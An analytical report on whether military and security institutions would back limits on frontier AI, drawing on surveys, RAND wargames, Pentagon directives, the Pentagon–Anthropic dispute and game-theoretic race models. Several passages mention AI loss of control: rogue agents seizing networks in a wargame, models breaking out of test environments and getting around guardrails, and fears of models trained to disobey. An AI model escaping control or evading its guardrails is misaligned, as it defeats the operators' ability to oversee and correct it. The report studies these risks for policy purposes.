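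### Which limits the respondents favored

Neither the main findings nor the thirteen additional charts in Appendix A include a question about slowing or halting frontier AI, the two strongest forms of restraint, so the published results don't directly measure support for either. The appendix mostly covers cyber defense, nuclear forces, and biological and chemical weapons. IST may have asked about slowing or halting and left out the answers, but this can't be checked without the questionnaire.

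The nearest substitute is a question about the balance between speed and safety in AI development. A balanced approach was chosen by 38 percent, while 32 percent leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it and 29 percent leaned toward speed or strongly prioritized it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but in a sample of 111 the difference is three or four people. The gap is wider among those with strong positions, with 12 percent strongly prioritizing safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritizing speed. The sample probably overrepresents people worried about AI, so the near tie suggests that a representative sample might well have leaned toward speed.

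Respondents gave a clearer answer when IST asked what kind of AI to develop. Given four combinations of autonomy and purpose, only 10 percent would prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose systems. Another 28 percent preferred general-purpose systems with little autonomy, 28 percent preferred highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and 22 percent wanted systems limited in both respects. The least popular combination is close to what the leading laboratories are trying to build. But respondents who would not prioritize such systems would not necessarily forbid them, and an officer might prefer a narrow system simply because it is easier to test.

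Support was strongest for limits on use. Nearly all practitioners said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Seventy percent would forbid AI to start military actions that could escalate between states, and 67 percent would forbid autonomous cyber operations. Fifty-six percent would ban lethal action without human authorization, and 52 percent supported the least popular red line, a ban on AI in mass surveillance. The Pentagon had cut contracts with Anthropic after the company refused to allow similar uses, so many practitioners were closer to Anthropic's position than to the Pentagon's on this point.

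Sixty-one percent also wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, with 10 percent opposed and 17 percent uncertain. (This is a separate result from the other 61 percent.) Fourteen people chose "Other", mostly to give conditional support, because they doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement or wanted nonbinding norms first. The question was about weapons, and an agreement on autonomous drones, for example, would not restrict which models a company could train.

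Respondents had little faith in international coordination, which a shared limit on AI development would need. They rated several ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk on a scale from one to five, and coordination came last, with scores spread across the whole scale. By contrast, 74 percent gave model testing and evaluation a four or a five. This does not contradict the vote for arms control, since a person can support negotiations and expect little from them. But a limit on the pace of development that China did not share would have to overcome the fear that a rival would profit, and these respondents doubted coordination, the most obvious remedy.

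Many also doubted that the government could judge the danger for itself. According to Cybersecurity Dive's account of the survey, they worried that its dependence on the industry's expertise exposed it to regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant to govern them. Several disliked the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024, because it would deepen that dependence. They objected to relying on a few firms, and that objection would apply even if AI were perfectly controllable.

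These opinions are not policy. Nearly half of the respondents with government experience had worked at the Defense Department. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the department's January 2026 AI strategy contains the sentence "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials routinely carry out policies they would not have chosen, so private unease in a confidential survey does not mean the department will act on it.

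### Retired officials who signed for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute released the best-known public call for a halt on October 22, 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development would be done "safely and controllably".

Two of the signatories had held some of the highest national security posts in the United States. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama (Fortune, 2025). Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. CyberScoop lists both alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

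In this report's terms, the signatories asked for a halt, but only to the development of superintelligence. Work on less capable models could continue, at least until someone decided it was getting too close to superintelligence. The statement gives no threshold for that decision and no method of checking compliance. It also does not address what the United States should do if China refused to join, which most of Mullen's former colleagues would ask first. A retired officer could sign it believing that the ban must bind every country at once, or without having thought about enforcement.

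The signatures also do not show why people signed. The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, loss of control, national security risks and possible extinction, and any one of these might have been enough to persuade someone to sign.

Mullen and Rice both reached the top of the American national security system and later supported a prohibition on superintelligence, so the profession's habits of mind do not make that position impossible. But their signatures are poor evidence of how common the position is in serving institutions. Mullen retired in 2011 and Rice left the adviser's post in January 2017, both before anyone had built the current kind of AI model. The organizers also collected tens of thousands of signatures and advertised the most impressive ones. It is not known how many other former officials they approached, or how many of those declined.

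Shanahan may be a better guide to how a military professional with experience of AI would respond, because he led the Pentagon's early work on it. In the survey's foreword, he and Reiner argue that the laboratories face more uncertainty about loss of control than they have publicly admitted. They want government and industry to build the capacity to test AI systems "rather than pouring resources into the capability race everyone is already running". They do not ask for a ban or a pause. Testing could limit the pace of development if a failed test stopped a company from going further, but they do not propose that.

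### Officials in an invented crisis

RAND has asked officials and analysts what they would do, rather than only what they think. In its *Infinite Potential* exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior members of the National Security Council, who must advise the president on a crisis caused by AI. Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year and describes the purpose as "not prediction but preparedness".

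*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a loss-of-control scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played together in the last run.

The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories.

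Almost everything the players recommended depended on whom they blamed for the attack, even though the deaths and damage were the same whoever the attacker was. If China had launched it, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They recognized that the government could not do both. Their responses fit the theory that security institutions usually choose acceleration because they usually name a rival state as the threat.

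The players then listed what they wished the government already had. They wanted ways to shut down particular machines and networks, backup systems for essential services, experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model, and a back channel to China for this kind of emergency. They also wanted means to counterattack, ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every run, at least some players argued that defense against such attacks would probably also require AI, and they wanted plans for developing it quickly during the crisis.

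Smith and colleagues record no proposal to halt frontier AI, but the design of the exercise made one unlikely. By the second turn the agents were already loose, and canceling the next training run would not have recalled them. RAND also set out to collect useful capabilities and plans, assuming that American policy on advanced AI will develop mainly during crises rather than before them. The exercise is better evidence of how officials might respond after losing control than of what they would give up to avoid losing it. They responded largely as they would to any dangerous attacker, but they also included a call to Beijing, which was an important difference.

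A second scenario, Two Moonshots, comes closer to the choice between racing and restraint because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. The players first hear that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks for government support.

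Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This is some of the most direct evidence that fear of AI itself can move people in a simulated security council toward restraint, even if it means a smaller lead. It does not establish that the fear caused the preference, since players who already disliked a race may have been more inclined to believe in the danger. The players also did not have to answer to a president who had promised to win the race.

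The tools for acceleration were also more familiar. Players often proposed investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to government data, some of it classified. Players who expected whoever built AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted to move faster than the government's normal procedures would allow. Everyone had to judge whether the company had built what it claimed, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. Many of the practitioners in IST's survey believed that the US government lacks that ability.

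## Why armed forces want AI they can control

When the Institute for Security and Technology asked practitioners about AI in the US military, their most common worry was AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command. Officers have practical reasons to share this worry. An order is useful only if the unit that receives it obeys, and stops when ordered to. A general who agrees to a ceasefire, for example, needs every unit to stop firing at the agreed time.

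Officers also plan around failure. Artillery units know roughly how far from its target a shell may land, and they keep friendly infantry outside that distance. A weapon that fails often in a known way is much easier for them to work with than one that fails rarely in ways nobody foresaw, which is closer to how current AI models fail.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system relied on software to identify incoming threats and had only seconds to overrule it. The software misidentified a British Tornado, and later an American F/A-18, as enemy missiles. Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft and killed three aviators. The Army kept the weapon but changed how crews used it. An army can do a good deal about a system it finds hard to control without asking anyone to stop building such systems.

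### The American rules

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. The last, "governable", requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and requires that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In effect, all of the department's AI, including office software, must have an off switch. The principle includes no method for proving that the switch would work on a model capable of getting around it, which was a remote concern in 2020.

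The rules for weapons are older and more exact. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

The directive does not ban such weapons. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, designers must let a weapon's commander and operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a summary from the Department of War (a secondary name the Defense Department has used since September 2025). The appropriate level can vary. A person might approve every shot one weapon fires, but choose only the place and time for another and let it find its own targets.

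Other provisions are closer to engineering requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. An unmanned weapon that depends on an operator to choose its targets may not pick new ones when jamming cuts the link. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new lethal autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The first review limits development, but only of weapons the Pentagon is buying.

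The directive is meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The 2012 version listed possible causes, such as human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks. The list was open-ended, but these causes are all accidents or an enemy's work, and a model that understood an instruction and found a way around it would be neither. The directive also has little to do with a language model that ranks targets for a staff officer, because the model is not itself a weapon and a person still decides. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because nobody can agree on what the central term, "autonomous weapons", means.

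Allies use similarly flexible phrases. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, British forces work under "appropriate human oversight" and NATO under "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee has to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its work covers how the military would adopt such systems and how it would reduce their risks. Members could in principle recommend against using a system that nobody can control, but the law gives them no power over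 the companies that might build one.

### Human decision over nuclear weapons

The rules are firmest for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar policy into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, under which the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires "positive human actions".

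In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that policy has kept AI out of launch decisions. But they add that AI is spreading through the sensors, warning systems and decision aids that inform those decisions, and that the distinction needs watching. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If the warning came from an AI system, the president would still make the decision but might have little basis for rejecting the warning.

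The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded a Biden memorandum of October 2024 and its "associated guidance". That guidance probably included a framework, issued with the Biden memorandum, that forbade agencies to remove the human from decisions on nuclear use. The policy that Congress enacted is still law, so the practical effect may be small.

### Orders to move faster

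On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a six-page AI strategy signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It contains the sentence Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, which ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment, but he presumably means what AI researchers mean, a match between what a system does and what people want from it. If so, he accepts that some systems will not quite do what their users want, and judges that waiting for better ones would be riskier.

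Based on that judgment, the strategy sets a deadline of 30 days after public release for getting the latest models to troops. Officials must treat a supplier's ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion when they buy. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Read literally, that means it could waive the reviews under Directive 3000.09, which are department policy. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in testing and other areas, which could mean either cutting tests or removing whatever slows them down. One of his seven flagship projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

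The armed services seem to have accepted the message. The Navy's strategy repeats the trade-off over alignment, according to The Decoder. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, though many use it for routine office work.

Hegseth is also reorganizing the forces around autonomy. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials aim to have it working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the officials wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not grant it.

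Trump's June memorandum orders faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers work on. Agencies must prioritize research on both, and the memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI.

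In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the memorandum and the executive order on frontier models as a turn toward caution. He attributes this turn partly to evidence of models getting around their programmed guardrails. His view that policy has become more cautious has some support, since the administration had previously talked mainly about removing barriers. But the memorandum's stated concerns are slow adoption, dependence on suppliers and the chain of command, and it does not mention models that resist their operators.

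The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the once-obscure directive had become central to an argument about whether the government has adequate guardrails on AI in military operations. The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

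Some of the pressure to keep strict rules comes from people who make military arguments. On June 12, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops if the revised directive shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published six questions from the letter, including how the directive would prevent friendly fire and whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would close their bases and airspace to US forces. An officer could share these concerns without having an opinion about AI safety in general.

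Congress may settle some of these questions. A Senate committee has approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the path to final passage as uncertain.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An officer who asks for AI under control usually means a system that obeys the commander, while a developer may mean one that stays within limits the developer has set. These two ideas of control came into open conflict in 2026.

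Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told it to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

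On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to yield. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

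The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, who appoints the people who run the military, but they have no say over who runs a software company. "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief", wrote Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, in a post quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also raised a practical objection. He said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to request them. An officer under missile attack would have no time to call. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, which would leave the military with "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

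Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer similarly argued that a government dissatisfied with the model could choose not to buy it.

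Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because it thought they might not do what the commander wanted, a failure the Pentagon's directive has aimed to prevent since 2012. On this point the two sides mostly disagreed about who should decide when a system is ready. The objection to mass surveillance went further, because Anthropic would presumably have opposed it even if Claude did the work perfectly.

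Two courts have reached different conclusions under different statutes. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views. She found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally determined that the company was a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about contract terms and written, "I think we are very close here".

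The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend a separate designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

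On the technical question, the two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic cannot access a model already running on a military network, but it decides how to train the next one, and any hidden flaw would come with that model. The Pentagon protects itself by testing each new model before approving it, but Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time for those tests.

The government also conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If testers cannot tell whether a supplier has secretly trained a model to disobey, they probably cannot tell whether a model has learned to disobey by accident. Michael's fear of sabotage was therefore close to safety researchers' fears about models that nobody has sabotaged. But the Pentagon drew a conclusion only about Anthropic, and agreed to take similar technology from its rival OpenAI.

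The June memorandum applied the Pentagon's position more widely by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This is reasonable from a commander's point of view, because a supplier that can switch off a system remotely can block operations that rely on it. The requirement also means that if a deployed model began to behave dangerously, its developer, who knows it best, could not shut it down.

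The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from former senior national security officials. They may have objected to how the government treated a contractor without sharing the contractor's views on weapons. Still, former senior officials evidently do not all agree with the Pentagon's leaders.

### Party command and "controllable" AI in China

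China's leaders have an additional reason to want AI they can control. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and Mao Zedong's principle that the Party commands the gun is still doctrine. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and political officers serve alongside commanders. A weapon that acted outside its orders would be a dangerous accident in any country, but in China it would also weaken the Party's control of the armed forces, on which its rule ultimately depends.

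Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", and he repeated the demand in April 2025. "Controllable" is as ambiguous in Chinese policy as in American policy. Chinese officials often call a chip or an operating system controllable when no foreign company or government can cut off the supply. A ministry could therefore make its AI more "controllable" by replacing American components, without making any system easier to stop. China's distrust of foreign suppliers resembles the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic, though Anthropic is an American company.

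Chinese military journals are a better guide to what specialists think of the technology. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's research center CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles about AI and warfare. The writers described problems with data, testing, communications networks and cybersecurity. Some also questioned whether commanders could trust AI systems, and worried that unreliable ones might escalate a conflict by mistake. The writers generally treated these problems as obstacles to overcome so that China could use military AI well, not as reasons to stop.

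The articles are limited as evidence because they largely predate today's language models, and their authors may have exaggerated China's weaknesses to attract funding. A Chinese military journal is also unlikely to print a direct challenge to Party policy. Still, the articles suggest that distrust of unreliable AI comes with military work and is not limited to democracies.

Distrust of officers could push the Party in the other direction. Xi has removed many senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission whom the Party expelled in October 2025. A leader who doubts his generals may want software that carries out orders from the center, if he trusts the software more than he trusts them.

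In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections and did not cover the warning systems that inform the decision. It was also easy to agree to, because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, whatever the other did. Even so, the United States and China, two rivals, publicly accepted the same limit on the use of AI, though they set no limit on the AI that either could build.

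### From controllable systems to limits on development

An officer who wants controllable AI will probably ask for harder tests, restrictions on use and more research on making models follow instructions. None of this requires AI companies to slow down, and the June memorandum orders testing and research alongside faster adoption. Successful alignment research might weaken the military case for restraint, since a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful in war.

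An officer would support limits on development only if they believed that the danger begins before the military takes delivery. Armed forces have traditionally left unsafe weapons in storage, where they do little harm. But a frontier model is already running on its developer's computers during training and testing. Some models broke out of their test environments in 2026. If a more capable one did so and nobody could stop it, rules about which systems troops may use would come too late.

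A second question, and probably the most important one, is whether newer models are easier or harder to control. Hegseth's strategy describes frontier models as "becoming smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, an officer who wants reliable AI should want the next model sooner. The Pentagon is well placed to investigate this. The June memorandum calls for an AI test range and standard testing methods, and a few years of results could show whether models become more or less predictable as their abilities grow. If the newest systems proved the least predictable, officers might take their own test results more seriously than a warning from outside.

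Even then, they might prefer more research to slower development. Slowing down makes sense only if methods of control are falling behind and need time to catch up. The military already accepts a version of this reasoning, since the first review under Directive 3000.09 can stop an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. But that review covers weapons the Pentagon is paying for. Companies build frontier models mainly for civilian customers, so the Pentagon would need new legal powers to impose a similar review on them.

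The Pentagon might well ask for restraints on AI development if it thought a model threatened the state. In the Anthropic dispute, its leaders threatened a company with exclusion from defense work, or with compulsion, within days. They used that pressure to remove limits because they thought the supplier's independence was the danger. They would have a reason to use the same pressure to slow a model's development only if they thought the model itself was dangerous.

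Armed forces that want AI they can control still fear their enemies. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, some senior US military leaders have said that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A commander who would normally refuse to field an unreliable drone might accept one if the alternative were to face an enemy's drones without any. That commander could still support a limit on development if it bound both sides, or if it left the country safer even if the enemy ignored it.

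## When a state gains by holding back

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show when a state should insist that a limit on AI also bind its rival, and when the state gains from observing a limit even if the rival ignores it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A state that signs a treaty therefore has a reason to cheat even when it is certain that its rival will comply. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The problem for a treaty is then to convince each side that the other will hold back.

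People who want the United States to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would press on if America stopped.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman replied to that view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a month after a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. They take two beliefs from advocates of a race and work out what else follows, without trying to show that superintelligence is close or that it would escape control. The first belief is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

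If both beliefs are true, a race could start a war. A nuclear power that expected its deterrent to become useless soon would have reason to attack the other side's data centers first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think that is nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for caution.

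The same beliefs imply that losing control of AI would be more dangerous. A system that could overpower the world's armies would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped. Escape would also be more likely. One state could pull so far ahead only if AI were improving extremely fast at the time, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. Even a controlled system could destroy what the race was meant to protect, because it would give the few people who ran it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

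Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

This is a good argument against someone who holds both beliefs, but its last step needs more support. A race can be terrible for everyone and still be a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on whether a state would rather race *alone* than have nobody race. Katzke and Futerman say that it would not if the dangers are "non-negligible", but a small danger might not outweigh a large prize. It helps to put numbers on both.

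### A two-state illustration

Suppose that two states each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. A sole winner gains W and the other state loses L. A loss-of-control catastrophe costs each of them C. Its probability is p if one state races and q if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. One state's expected payoffs are then:

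| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −(1−p)L − pC |
| State races | (1−p)W − pC | (1−q)(W−L)/2 − qC |

Against a rival that holds back, racing pays only while (1−p)W is greater than pC. It stops paying when p exceeds W/(W+C). If W and L are both 10 and C is 100, that threshold is 10/110, or about 9 percent. These figures are invented, and so are the probabilities below, but they show how the best choice changes with the danger:

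| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −7 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 25% | −12 | −28 | −25 | Hold back if the rival does |
| 20% | 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With p at 5 percent and q at 7 percent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each races and expects a payoff of −7, though both would get 0 if neither raced.

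With p at 20 percent and q at 25 percent, the two states are in a trust dilemma. A state that races against a restrained rival now gets −12. But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because it gets −25 by racing, which is slightly better than the −28 it gets by holding back.

When q rises to 30 percent, even that reason disappears. A state that holds back while its rival races has an 80 percent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 8. Joining the race would cancel that loss, since the state would be as likely to win as to lose. But it would also add ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 10. When q was 25 percent, joining added only five points, an expected loss of 5, so it was the better choice.

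Suppose a state in the trust dilemma believes its rival will hold back with probability r. Holding back then yields −28(1−r) on average, and racing yields −12r − 25(1−r). Holding back is at least as good when 12r ≥ 3(1−r), or when r is at least 20 percent. This threshold is low because a state that wrongly trusts a racer loses only 3 points compared with racing, while one that wrongly races against a restrained rival loses 12 compared with holding back.

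With Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs, the figure is even lower, about 11 percent. They argue on similar grounds that checks on a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect.

Their conclusion depends heavily on how bad being left behind would be. Elsewhere in the paper they imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it races. Similarly, if L in the illustration is raised to 100, equal to C, and p and q are both 10 percent, a state should hold back only if it is about 98 percent sure that its rival will too. Few intelligence services could be that sure about what happens in another country's laboratories. So imperfect checks are enough only for institutions that consider defeat by a rival much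 less bad than losing control. Many officers have spent their careers treating such a defeat as the worst possible outcome.

Inspections and intelligence could raise a state's confidence in its rival, and a credible threat of sabotage could make racing alone less attractive.

### Estimates decide which game officials think they are in

Nobody knows p, so officials act on their estimates of it. Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment," which in effect placed the United States below the threshold. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about whether to race depending on which danger worried them more, roughly as the model predicts for people who disagree about p and C.

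The threshold also depends on the size of C relative to W. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, derives the same formula from a similar model. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, its probability must exceed 50 percent before a pact to hold back becomes stable. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and at ninety-nine times it is 1 percent. Because L does not appear in the formula, a greater fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does raise the confidence each side needs in the other.

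The Institute for Security and Technology's survey shows why officials have to estimate p and C together. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance of AI escaping human control. Even at that probability, the respondent would be indifferent between racing and restraint if such an event were only twice as bad as winning is good, because the threshold would also be 33 percent. Most respondents thought a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths was much less likely. If that were ten times as bad as winning is good, their estimates would favor racing. The comparison is rough because the survey did not ask about the effects of a race.

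Two states may also disagree about the danger. Suppose American officials put p at 20 percent and q at 25 percent, while Chinese officials put them at 5 and 7 percent. China races whatever America does. American officials who know this expect −28 from holding back and −25 from racing, so they race too, despite believing that this carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If they put q at 30 percent, they would hold back, but China would still race. Officials who fear loss of control therefore have a reason to share their evidence with the rival, which is unusual in military affairs. The rival has a reason to doubt that evidence, because a state that secretly thought the danger was small would also want its competitor to stop.

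### What other models assume

In the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), teams compete to build powerful AI by cutting back on safety. More enmity between the teams makes disaster more likely, and better information about a rival's progress can too. But the model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat by its bitterest enemy, which makes it much harder for fear of disaster to outweigh fear of losing.

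Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) is about states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is weak, that state gambles only if it catches up. A capable state that is behind a bitter enemy will cut corners on safety. So whether a narrow lead is safer than a wide one depends on how much the two states hate to lose to each other.

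*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a simpler model in which two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Each weighs the harm that racing would do to both against the extra value it can expect from a better chance of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared harm is smaller. If it is larger, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable. In the model, one racing country causes all of the shared harm and a second adds none, so a country always does better to race if the other does. The researchers acknowledge that this would change if a second racer increased the danger.

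The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion from a similar assumption. Once a race is under way, a state that waits will suffer as much from its rival's catastrophe as from its own. The harm cancels out when the state compares racing with waiting, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. Tan expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race either. The same holds in the two-state illustration if q equals p and the rival is certain to race, since the state then compares −pC from racing with −(1−p)L − pC from holding back. If the rival might hold back, p and C matter again. Tan's result is therefore best read as a warning about timing, since restraint is much easier to agree on before each side has concluded that the other is committed to racing.

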